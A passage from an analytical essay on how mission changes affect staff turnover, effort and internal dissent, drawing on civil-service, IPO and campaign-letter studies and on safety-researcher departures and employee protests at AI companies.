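Out of every 100 senior officials, about 20 would have left anyway and six more left in the least favourable political conditions. News reports would probably say instead that the last figure is 30.9% higher than the first.

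A new president had little effect on departures among staff in the grades just below the senior executives, who were 0.4 percentage points less likely to leave in the president's first year. Bolton and colleagues suspect these staff were waiting for their bosses' jobs. If so, departures at the top give those below a reason to stay and get on with the new leadership.

The mismatch effect disappeared after the third year, and among senior executives it reversed in a president's second term. Appointees may have learned to trust the career staff. Alternatively, the officials who disagreed most may have left and been replaced by people who found the new policies easier to accept, in which case the old staff would be a less reliable check.

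The figures do not show that officials left over policy. New appointees often shut career executives out of decisions, and an executive may leave for that reason even if they don't mind the policy. Jobs elsewhere also mattered. A five-point difference in local unemployment changed senior executives' yearly departure rate by about 1.5 points, almost as much as a new president did.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu studied the same workforce in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* and found strong partisan cycles among political appointees but none in the civil service. They matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration, so they knew each official's party and did not have to infer it from the agency. Their result can be reconciled with the finding above, since 110 extra departures would hardly show up in a workforce of millions. Together, the two studies suggest that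 most public servants stay through a change of mission, and that any extra departures are concentrated among the few who had influence over the old one.

### Inventors after a stock-market listing

Listing a company's shares brings in new owners and gives staff money they can spend. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied how this affects a company's inventors by comparing American companies that completed a listing with others that applied and then withdrew. Simply comparing companies before and after listing would mislead, because many list just after a breakthrough and would have become less inventive anyway. A 2011 draft by Bernstein covers 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew. All of them held patents and applied between 1985 and 2003.

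Companies that withdraw may still differ from those that go ahead, so Bernstein used chance movements in the Nasdaq index. A fall during the two months after a company applies makes it more likely to withdraw, but should not otherwise affect how original its inventions are years later, compared with other inventions in the same field.

Suppose that two-thirds of companies list when the market rises and one-third when it falls. The market then changes the decision of only one company in three. If companies that faced a rising market later score 10 points lower for originality on average, listing must have lowered the scores of that third by an average of 30 points.

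Bernstein measured the quality of a company's patents by how often later patents cited them. Going public did not change the number of patents, but it lowered their quality by about 50% according to the 2011 draft and about 40% according to later summaries. Inventors became roughly 18% more likely to leave, according to Jonathan Dworin's summary of the study, and more likely to start new companies. Skilled inventors were prominent among those who left. Among inventors who stayed, patent quality fell by 48%, according to the think tank Third Way. The newly public companies also hired new inventors and bought other firms for their technology. Patents acquired this way made up more than a fifth of their portfolios within five years.

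There are two main explanations. Inventors who have become rich may lose interest or leave to do something else, or managers who worry about the share price may choose safer projects that inventors find dull. Bernstein could not rule out the first but found some support for the second. Where the chief executive also chaired the board, and so had less to fear from shareholders, quality fell less and inventors were less likely to leave. The second explanation would fit a loss of mission match, since the work became less ambitious than what the inventors had joined to do.

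Patenting is very different from safety testing, and most of these companies had no mission in the sense that Anthropic has one. Both this study and the federal one also leave Hirschman's prediction partly untested, because neither separates the effect of commitment from that of outside job offers. Senior officials and skilled inventors may care more about the work than their colleagues do, but they also have better offers. For an organisation that depends on its staff to find faults, losing the most able could be as harmful as losing the most committed.

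### Departures from AI companies

Anthropic was founded after the first large departure over safety at an AI company, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology. Fortune also reports a concern that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety, which amounts to a complaint about changed priorities. Some of Nolan's sources added that personal conflict between Amodei and Altman played a part, which a founder trying to attract safety researchers has little reason to emphasise.

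In 2024, OpenAI lost many more of its safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit in April. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May. Together they had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team after he left, although some members continued similar work on other teams.

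Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He also said that safety staff were increasingly marginalised and that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, seemed to have been consolidating power since the board crisis.

Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but he was guessing at their reasons. At least one of them publicly gave a different account. John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic that August, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

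Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024. He said that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. But he said he was leaving to publish more freely and be more independent, and he did not present his exit as a protest against a change of goals. OpenAI also disbanded his team.

Several people left in public within a few days in February 2026, which Tech Brew's *One exit after another* treated as a single story about safety. The details are more mixed:

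- Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and of crises well beyond AI. Sharma did not identify a particular change in Anthropic's goals and planned to study poetry.
- Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig argued that they would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. This was an objection to a specific change in how OpenAI made money.
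- Joshua Achiam did not leave. OpenAI closed the seven-person mission alignment team that Achiam led, which it had set up in 2024 to keep AGI development true to its founding purpose. Achiam said that the team's work was "wrapping up" and became the company's "chief futurist."
- Two co-founders left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with friendly farewells. Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

OpenAI had also dismissed a safety executive that January, after she opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. The company cited an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from such a case whether an internal check failed, but colleagues who suspect it did may become more cautious even if they are wrong.

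Soon afterwards Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon. Like Hitzig, she objected to one decision. *Mission as Management*, an account of Anthropic's culture by the commentator Meyer, attributes her resignation to how quickly OpenAI moved into the deal after the government blacklisted Anthropic.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was the most widely read of all. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon objected to the race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which he could do without believing that Anthropic had changed its goals. Shaya Zarkesh, who had left a week or so earlier with far less attention, did describe a change, saying the company had gradually come to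 accept faster progress.

Leike, Hitzig, Kalinowski and Zarkesh each pointed to something their employer had changed, while Brundage, Sharma and Coxon were concerned with broader dangers. People can also lose commitment to a mission that has not changed, if they come to believe that the organisation cannot achieve it or that the world has become more dangerous. Counting every safety resignation as a response to a changed mission would therefore overstate how many people leave for that reason.

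### How many people leave

These are a few people from companies with thousands of employees, and they are unrepresentative because a researcher who writes that the world is in peril will get more coverage than one who moves to a competitor for better hours. About 6.2% of federal employees leave in an average year, according to Bolton and colleagues. At that rate, a company with 5,300 staff would lose about 330 people a year even if its mission didn't change.

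AI companies rarely publish attrition by team, so most of the figures come from outsiders. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that keeps its own database of careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. These estimates are consistent with people moving to the company whose mission they prefer, but Anthropic's value was also rising fast at the time, which gave employees a financial reason to stay. The estimates cover people who joined Anthropic when it was small, and they predate its February 2026 decision to narrow its promise to pause.

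A newer estimate seems to point the other way. The investor Paul Kedrosky puts the median tenure of Anthropic's employees at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is mostly a measure of hiring. If a company doubles its staff in nine months and nobody leaves, half its employees will have been there for less than nine months. The estimate still matters for safety culture, because it would mean about half the staff arrived around or after the time Anthropic changed its pause commitment.

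Growth can also hide departures. Suppose a company has 30 safety researchers, loses 14 of them and hires 20 new ones. A headcount would show that the team had grown to 36, but nearly half of the original researchers, who knew the company's systems and remembered its promises, would be gone.

Kokotajlo's figures for OpenAI are unusual because they concern a particular group. A loss of 14 of 30 people within months is far greater than the three-year loss among senior federal officials in the least favourable case. But the figure is one critic's count and depends on who is included in the group. OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its existing products, and a spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record.

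### What delays leaving

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that staff earn them in stages over several years. Anyone who leaves early gives up their unvested shares. A researcher due to receive $3 million in shares over the next year would have to dislike the new goals very much to leave now, and may decide to wait.

Vesting discourages a researcher from joining an outside watchdog more than from joining another AI company. A rival company can offer its own shares to replace the unvested shares the researcher would lose, while a regulator or nonprofit usually cannot.

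Until May 2024, OpenAI also used shares to discourage criticism. It asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing even their vested shares. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms that month. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and within days the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, which by his account put about 85% of his family's wealth at risk.

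Such terms make leaving expensive only for people who speak out afterwards. They can keep a resignation from alerting outsiders. They also distort the historical record, since employees who gave no reason for leaving OpenAI before May 2024 may still have had one.

Some people stay because they expect their replacement to be worse, like the nurse whose clinic was ready to hire an enthusiast. Hirschman saw the same reasoning in officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign from Lyndon Johnson's administration. He noted that it becomes more persuasive as things get worse, because having a sensible person inside seems more important when the danger is greater.

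A researcher who fears that AI could kill everyone may stay because of that fear, believing that a replacement would be worse. That belief may be right, but it is hard to test, since someone who stays never sees what a replacement would have done. Kokotajlo had begun to consider leaving OpenAI before the board crisis of November 2023 but stayed until April 2024. He told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference there but regretted not leaving sooner.

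### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 weakened one of the reasons to stay, because many employees no longer need a salary. At the offer price, employees held shares worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. The average is misleading, because at least 400 early recruits held $100 million or more and a typical recent recruit must have held far less.

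Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. For someone with the average holding, the first 10% was worth over $4 million before tax. In MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an investor who read the prospectus puts the first-day total at up to 315 million shares, held by directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants. More shares, from various holders, become eligible for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and the rest follow in stages over about a year.

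These limits on selling, known as a *lock-up*, are different from vesting. Since former employees could also sell on the first day, that part of the lock-up gave nobody a reason to stay. But a lock-up may give people a reason to keep quiet. An employee with $20 million in shares that they cannot yet sell would lose $2 million if their public criticism lowered the price by 10%, whether they spoke before or after resigning. Once they have sold, they have less money at risk if they leave or object.

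The listing could therefore strengthen the internal check or remove it. A researcher who is already rich can tell a manager to delay a launch without worrying about the next pay review, or can leave. Bernstein's results suggest that more of the skilled people will leave. But this effect was weaker in companies whose managers had less to fear from shareholders, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters.

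Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* appeared on the day of the listing. By early December there was no public count of departures, and two weeks would be too short to judge in any case. People who are waiting for money have good reason to stay until after the annual results. If many leave then, it will be hard to distinguish those who objected to Anthropic's direction from those who had been waiting to retire.

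Some employees had left Anthropic before its listing. TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, a Chinese article from 5 November, reported three senior departures within two weeks from the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of the three, its head of product, went to OpenAI. That move does not fit the explanation that people leave Anthropic only because it has become too much like its rivals.

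### Where leavers go

A safety researcher who moves to a rival takes their skills and some of their influence with them. Leike and Schulman both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, continuing their alignment work at a company they presumably thought would make better use of it. Whether such moves benefit the public depends on what each company loses and learns from them.

Suppose two companies each have 10 safety researchers, and each company's yearly chance of a serious accident is 20% divided by its number of safety researchers, or 2%. If five researchers move from the first company to the second, the first company's risk rises to 4% and the second's falls to about 1.3%. The total risk rises even though the second company is safer, because each researcher reduces risk more at a company that has fewer of them. The move could still reduce the total if the first company had been ignoring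 its researchers.

Many job moves have little to do with safety. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios, the prominent researchers Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google, one for OpenAI and the other for Anthropic. Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines and, according to a report that Axios cites, was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI. With so many people changing companies, a manager may not be able to tell which resignations were meant as criticism.

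Amodei asks Anthropic's new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*. Hirschman thought that managers learn from exit that something is wrong, but not what. When people give a reason for refusing an offer, managers learn both, and a competitor that hears the same reason several times may change its policy. The method would work equally well on Anthropic if people who leave it or refuse its offers gave their reasons too.

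Others who left have tried to provide that check from outside the companies. Steven Adler's Guidelight AI Standards sets benchmarks, Brundage founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers, and Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing. These people can now speak without asking a manager, and an auditor can examine several companies at once. But the former employees no longer see internal test results unless a company shares them, and what they remember goes out of date within months.

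Former employees cannot stop a launch unless somebody with authority listens. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left OpenAI, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. They argued that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September.

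## Whether those who stay work less

Most employees stay when their organisation's goals change. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that those who valued the old goals will then put in less effort. That prediction is hard to test because few employers can measure effort, and people who dislike a new goal may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The best evidence comes from studies that follow the same people as their fit with the organisation's mission changes, or that assign people to a cause at random.

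### The same officials under different presidents

Spenkuch and colleagues, who found almost no partisan turnover among American civil servants, also asked whether officials do worse work under a president of the other party. They studied procurement officers, who select the government's suppliers and oversee the contracts. These officers do similar work in every department, and the government records both the expected and the final cost of each contract.

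The contract database usually includes the email address of the officer in charge. From the names in those addresses, the researchers linked 15,187 officers to their personnel records and party registration. The sample covers about 1.08 million contracts for services and works between 2004 and 2019, outside the Department of Defense. The researchers measured performance by the cost overrun:

overrun = (final cost − expected cost) / expected cost

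The average overrun was 18.6%.

Democratic and Republican officers may differ in many ways other than politics, so the researchers compared each officer's contracts under different presidents. When Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush in 2009, Democratic officers came to share the president's party and Republican officers no longer did. The following invented figures show how the comparison works.

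| | Overrun under Bush | Overrun under Obama | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic officers | 19.0% | 19.9% | +0.9 points |
| Republican officers | 18.0% | 21.1% | +3.1 points |

Anything that raised costs everywhere, such as a new regulation, would affect both rows. The Republicans' overruns rose by 2.2 points more than the Democrats'. Because one group lost a match while the other gained one, the effect of a single match is half of that, or 1.1 points.

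The real estimate was also 1.1 points. That is about 6% of the average overrun, or $1,100 on a contract expected to cost $100,000. A 2021 draft by Spenkuch and colleagues put it at 8%. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers compared only officers in the same department and year. It was the same size when Donald Trump succeeded Obama and the two parties changed places, so it does not reflect a reaction to one president. Before each handover, overruns in the two groups had followed similar trends.

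Most of the effect came from larger contracts, which tend to be more complicated and to depend more on the officer's effort. On contracts of at least $25,000, overruns were 1.8 points lower when the officer matched the president. On smaller ones the difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A match made no clear difference to delays overall, but it shortened them by about 4% on contracts expected to last roughly five months or more.

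In Spenkuch, Teso and Xu's *Supplement to “Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations”* (2023), about 4.6% of procurement officers left the civil service each year, and those mismatched with the president were not clearly more likely to leave than the others.

### Whether morale explains the overruns

Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that managers gave easier contracts to officers who shared the president's party. Officers handled about as many contracts when their party matched the president's as when it didn't, and the contracts were similar in size, length and predicted overruns. Matched officers were no more likely than others to be promoted for good performance. They also opened contracts to competition about as often as other officers and received a similar number of bids, so the difference probably arose while they were overseeing the work.

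The researchers tested their preferred explanation, morale, with 5.6 million responses to the government's staff survey from 2006 to 2020. The survey is anonymous and does not record party affiliation, so they estimated each respondent's chance of being a Democrat from their sex, minority status and department. They then compared how the answers of likely Democrats and other staff changed when the president's party changed.

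Under Democratic presidents, likely Democrats reported higher morale and identified more closely with their agency's mission. Both effects were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. According to the supplement by Spenkuch and colleagues, the effect on individual answers was 0.11 standard deviations for the statement that one's work relates to the agency's goals, 0.07 for willingness to put in extra effort, and less than 0.03 for liking the kind of work one does. Under Republican presidents, these employees seem to have liked their work about as much but felt less connected to its purpose.

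Likely Democrats also reported trusting their supervisors more and getting more feedback from them when a Democrat was president, so some of the change in morale may reflect how supervisors treated them. The survey also cannot show whether the officers whose morale fell were the ones whose contracts ran over budget. Spenkuch and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

The effect on overruns is modest for such a visible change of leadership, perhaps because a president's party is only a loose measure of mission match in this job. An officer who buys cleaning services for a laboratory does much the same work under either party. Spenkuch and colleagues add that people who join the civil service may expect to serve presidents they disagree with, which could soften the effect. Someone who joined a company for one particular promise has not accepted in advance that its goals may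 change.

### Stuffing envelopes for the other candidate

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, created much sharper mismatches. They ran their experiment during the 2012 American election campaign, a few weeks after surveying students at their college about politics. They had 207 students address and stuff letters to the college's donors in a laboratory for 15 minutes without pay, to measure how fast each could work.

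Next, they assigned each student at random to spend 15 minutes on campaign letters for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. The letters set out the candidate's platform, and the students addressed them to independent voters in Ohio. Every student received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar for each letter. The table shows the average number of letters.

| | $20 only | $20 plus a payment per letter |
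| --- | --- | --- |
| Working for the candidate they opposed | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| Working for the candidate they favoured | 14.7 | 16.6 |

Overall, matched students completed 72% more letters than mismatched students, mostly because many mismatched students refused to work. About a third of the mismatched students completed no campaign letters, compared with one of the 104 matched students. Among students who did some work, matched students completed about 19% more. Employees can seldom refuse all work and keep their jobs, so the 19% figure may be a better guide to what happens in a company, although it leaves out the students who objected most strongly.

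Paying per letter raised mismatched students' output by 86%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between them and the matched students who were paid only the $20. It raised matched students' output by only 13%. Besley and Ghatak's formula sets effort equal to the bonus plus the value of the mission, so the same bonus should raise both groups' effort by the same amount. The matched students may already have been working about as fast as they could.

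Money can therefore make up for much of a poor match when an employer can count the output, but matched students still completed nearly five more letters when both groups received the payment. The published version of *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2016) likewise reports that performance pay mostly affected mismatched workers.

The students had also placed themselves and both candidates on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Those one step away from their assigned candidate completed about as many letters as those at the same point. Students three steps away completed 5.6 fewer, and those four steps away completed 6.9 fewer. If employees respond similarly to a mission that shifts gradually, they may keep working normally through the early steps and then slow down sharply. The experiment did not test this, because no student's match changed during it.

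### Losing a good match and acquiring a bad one

Comparing matched and mismatched people does not show whether a match raises effort or a mismatch lowers it. The procurement study has this limitation because its main estimate only compares contracts whose officers share the president's party with contracts whose officers do not.

Carpenter and Gong tried to separate the two effects by finding students who cared little about either candidate. Their earlier survey had asked each student to divide $100 between themselves and a campaign, with a small chance that the researchers would carry out the decision. Carpenter and Gong treated students who kept all the money as neutral. These students completed an average of 12.8 letters, compared with 15.8 for the other matched students and 7.3 for the mismatched ones. After adjustment for differences between the groups, a match raised output by 27% and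 a mismatch lowered it by 43%.

Based on the unadjusted averages, an employee who stops caring about the mission would do about 19% less work, and one who comes to oppose it would do about 54% less. However, students were not randomly assigned to the neutral group, and a student with strong political views may still keep $100 because they need it.

*The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (Burbano, 2021) had a better comparison group. Burbano recruited about 780 freelancers on the online labour market Upwork, according to Columbia Business School, and surveyed their views on social and political issues. Some learned the employer's position on an issue unrelated to its business, while a control group heard nothing about it.

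In a translation task, workers who agreed with their employer's stated position did no more extra work than a control group that heard no position. Those who disagreed did much less, and their work was worse. They averaged 103 extra words, 62% fewer than the control group's 272, according to Ivy Exec, a careers site. Because the workers chose how much extra to do, this is a closer parallel to careful work that no manager demands. Bondi, Burbano and Dell'Acqua's *When Not to Talk Politics in Business* describes the wider research on how people respond to such positions as mixed.

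These two experiments suggest that opposition to a cause lowers effort more than support raises it. Working for somebody else's cause may not lower effort if the worker doesn't oppose it. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (Cassar, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants raised money for a charity they had chosen, some for a charity another participant had chosen, and some for no charity. Both kinds of donation increased effort. Few people object to a charity, whereas many students objected to Romney or Obama.

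If staff think a company's old and new purposes are both worthwhile, they may keep up most of their effort after the change. They are more likely to work less if they think the new purpose is harmful.

### People who chose the mission

When experiments assign people to a cause, the effect on effort depends on how many of them care about it. *Pro-social missions and worker motivation* (Fehrler and Kosfeld, 2014) describes a laboratory job market in which participants could choose the mission of their job but, to the researchers' surprise, worked no harder than a control group without a mission. In a second experiment, participants could choose between a job with their preferred mission and an ordinary one. About a third took the mission job even when it cost them more, and these people worked substantially harder.

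*Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause* reports a similar result from a field experiment with 246 short-term workers. Workers who had chosen a job with a social purpose outperformed those randomly assigned to the same job by about half a standard deviation. Among the assigned workers, the social purpose improved performance only for those who already had a prosocial attitude.

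An organisation that hires people who respond to its mission can lose more effort if the mission stops motivating them. Suppose a third of people work 30% harder for a mission and the rest do not respond to it. A randomly chosen workforce would work 10% harder on average, while a workforce made up only of people who respond would work 30% harder. If the mission then stopped motivating anyone, the selected workforce would lose three times as much extra effort as the random one. Average effects from random assignment may therefore understate the loss at a company that hired people for its mission.

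Such a company may also have weaker bonuses to motivate staff once its mission changes. In Cassar's experiment, employers who did not care about the charity exploited their workers' motivation by offering them less for each unit of output. This saves money while the mission lasts. But among the students in Carpenter and Gong's experiment, mismatched workers completed 57% fewer letters than matched ones on fixed pay, and only 29% fewer when both groups were paid for each letter. An employer that has replaced bonuses with a mission is closer to the fixed-pay group.

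There is less evidence on people who work for a cause professionally. Gerhards (2015), in *The incentive effects of missions*, ran an experiment with employees of a non-governmental organisation, varying how well a project's mission matched their own, and then repeated it with students. Carpenter and Gong report that a match raised effort by 32% in an early version of that research, the largest gain among the earlier experiments they list.

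### A mission that looks like marketing

Staff may agree with a mission and still doubt that their managers mean it. Cassar and Meier (2021) studied a related problem in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, a field experiment on using charitable donations to motivate workers. Donations could backfire when the employer used them as a tool to get more work done. The harm was greater when the donation depended on the worker's performance, and among workers who did not care about the charity.

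In an earlier version of the study, which describes an experiment with an Italian firm, Cassar and Meier (2017) report that financial incentives, by contrast, raised effort even when the firm was open about using them for that purpose. Workers expect an employer to pay for output, but they may think less of one that appears to use a good cause to get it more cheaply.

A charitable scheme can be worse than none. Suppose, for example, that half of employers are decent and half are calculating, and that 40% of the decent ones and 80% of the calculating ones promise a donation for every extra task a worker completes. Out of 100 employers, 20 decent and 40 calculating ones make the promise, so a worker who hears it should put the chance that the employer is decent at one in three. Of the 40 employers that make no promise, 30 are decent, or three in four.

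If workers try harder for an employer they think is decent, the promise to donate reduces their effort by lowering their opinion of the employer. Workers who care about the charity also gain something from each donation, which may make up for this. Those who don't care get no such benefit, which fits Cassar and Meier's finding that they reacted most.

An insincere mission could do more damage at an AI company than at an employer that donates to charity. The charity receives the donation whatever the employer's motives, but a promise to develop AI safely is worth little if managers drop it when it becomes expensive. An employee who comes to believe that the promise was mainly for recruitment would think less of the managers and expect their own work to achieve less. In its statement, the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to recruit. Whether or not the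 accusation is true, it could lower effort among staff who believe it.

The experiment in *What drives motivated agents* also suggests that staff pay attention to their managers' commitment. It separated working for one's preferred mission from working for an employer who shares it, and participants mostly cared about the second. A company that keeps its mission statement but appoints leaders who seem not to believe in it could therefore get less effort from its staff.

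### From envelopes to safety tests

If employees put in less effort, the least visible parts of safety work would probably suffer first. A test engineer who skipped a required test would soon have to explain why, but hardly anyone would notice if the engineer stopped looking into results that seemed fine. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that a bonus for visible output would make this neglect more likely.

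Suppose an engineer tests whether an AI model can help with a dangerous task, and the model fails. The model may lack the ability, or a software error may have kept it from using a tool it needed. Finding out takes the engineer a day of reading the records of what the model did. Suppose also that 100 tests a year give reassuring results, and five of those results are wrong. An engineer who checks all 100 finds the five errors, while one who checks 20 chosen at random finds one on average, even though both file 100 reports on time.

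The procurement study offers some support for this, since the effect was largest on contracts where an officer's effort probably mattered most. It also shows that the change would be hard to see, because the average officer handled about 15 contracts a year, far too few for a manager to notice a one-point rise in overruns. Detecting the effect took data on a million contracts with comparable costs, and no AI company has that many comparable safety tests.

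No published study appears to have measured whether staff at AI companies work less after a change of mission. The closest evidence from private companies may be Bernstein's finding that inventors who stayed after a stock-market listing produced less influential patents. That decline could reflect duller projects or less effort.

The experiments differ from work at an AI company in ways that could make the real effect larger or smaller. Carpenter and Gong's students worked for 15 minutes and risked nothing by refusing. An employee has a salary, shares and a reputation to protect, and colleagues who will notice if they do nothing. Few people feel as hostile towards a business plan as they do towards a political party, so the experiment may also overstate how strongly employees would react.

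On the other hand, nothing serious depended on any one student's letters. People who believe their work affects whether AI causes a catastrophe may react far more strongly to a change in how their company handles that danger. Federal officers who dislike a president can also expect a new one within eight years, but employees who think their company has abandoned its purpose have no fixed date by which its leadership must change.

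### Why alarmed staff may work harder

Staff alarmed by a change of mission may put more effort into safety, because they think the danger has grown. The value of checking a test result depends on the chance that it hides a fault, the chance that nobody else will find the fault, and the harm it could do. Suppose an engineer at first puts the chance of a hidden fault at 2% and the chance that everyone else would miss it at 50%. Checking then has a 1% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise get through. If the company starts to hurry and the engineer revises these figures to 4% and 75%, that chance rises to 3%, which makes checking three times as valuable to someone who wants to prevent harm, even if they now think less of the company.

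Carpenter and Gong's experiment could not produce this result. A Democrat who stuffed envelopes for Romney helped Romney with every letter, and so could serve their own side only by doing less. A safety engineer who disapproves of the company's direction can serve the original mission by working harder, as long as managers act on what the engineer finds. If managers mainly use the test reports to reassure customers and regulators, harder work may help a release the engineer opposes, much as each letter helped Romney.

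Research on political volunteers gives some support to both predictions. Hensel, Hermle and colleagues (2018) truthfully told some canvassers for a major European party how much their colleagues intended to canvass. Those who had underestimated their colleagues' plans then did less themselves. They seem to have treated their colleagues' effort as a substitute for their own. By the same reasoning, an engineer who sees colleagues becoming careless might do more.

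*Political Activists Are Not Driven by Instrumental Motives*, which reports two field experiments, points to the opposite conclusion. Its null result casts doubt on the idea that activists work because they expect to persuade voters or advance their careers, and suggests that they value expressing their beliefs. Safety staff with similar motives would have less reason to work hard once the company no longer seemed to stand for their beliefs, even if they saw serious danger.

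The same person could also do both, working less on making the next model more powerful and more on finding its faults. A study that measured only total output would miss this shift, which might even improve safety. The shift might not last, since people who work longer hours out of alarm can become exhausted, particularly if managers ignore their findings.

A company could test these predictions by planting known faults in its test results and comparing how many its staff report before and after a change of policy. It would have to plant the faults rarely and without warning, because staff who expected them would look harder for a while, whatever they thought of the mission.

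## When staff who stay object

An employee who stays and objects can still see the test results and threaten to resign, but a manager can listen politely and then go ahead. Whether the objection changes a decision depends largely on the consequences of ignoring it. These may be more serious if many people object, if they have skills the company cannot replace, or if the objection is backed by public attention, the law or a formal vote. Staff at technology companies have tried all of these forms of pressure except votes, which Anthropic has only just created.

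### Numbers at Google

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of it early the next year. About 4,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Days later Pichai published the AI principles, including the weapons pledge that Google withdrew in 2025.

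The signers made up less than 5% of the workforce. A long list of names still protects the people on it. Suppose a company would dismiss up to 20 people over a protest, but no more because it would lose too much work. If 100 people sign, each has a one in five chance of losing their job. If 4,000 sign, the chance is one in 200. The first people to sign run most of the risk, and a protest can fail at that stage even if thousands of colleagues agree with it. Staff who care deeply about the mission matter here because they will sign while the list is short.

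Google gave up little money at first. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, although people at Google predicted much more in internal emails. The Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir, and Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in other areas. The pledge was a bigger concession, but it lasted less than seven years.

In a later protest, in April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. The company said those dismissed had disrupted their colleagues' work, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders. A sit-in disrupts more than a letter does, so the comparison between the two protests is imperfect. The job market had also changed. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs the year before, and its managers had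 less reason to worry about losing people.

### Scarce skills at OpenAI

A few researchers may achieve what took thousands of signatures at Google if their employer cannot replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes such a group at OpenAI and its rivals. They openly criticise their companies' strategies on social media, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

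By October 2026, these researchers could point to several changes at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had criticised. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill requiring more transparency and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation and from opposing candidates who supported it. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a dispute with the Trump administration.

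The people who pushed OpenAI to change its policy are taking credit for the change. A company spokesperson told Curi that there is a lot of internal debate, but that OpenAI's positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies said that a political backlash had made some regulation look inevitable and executives wanted to shape it. These three explanations can all be true, since a company that expects new rules anyway gives up little by agreeing with researchers who want them.

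The concessions also required little sacrifice. Cancelling a donation saved Brockman $25 million, and a state audit law would apply to OpenAI's competitors too. We can learn little from either about whether the same researchers could make OpenAI hold back a profitable model while its rivals released theirs.

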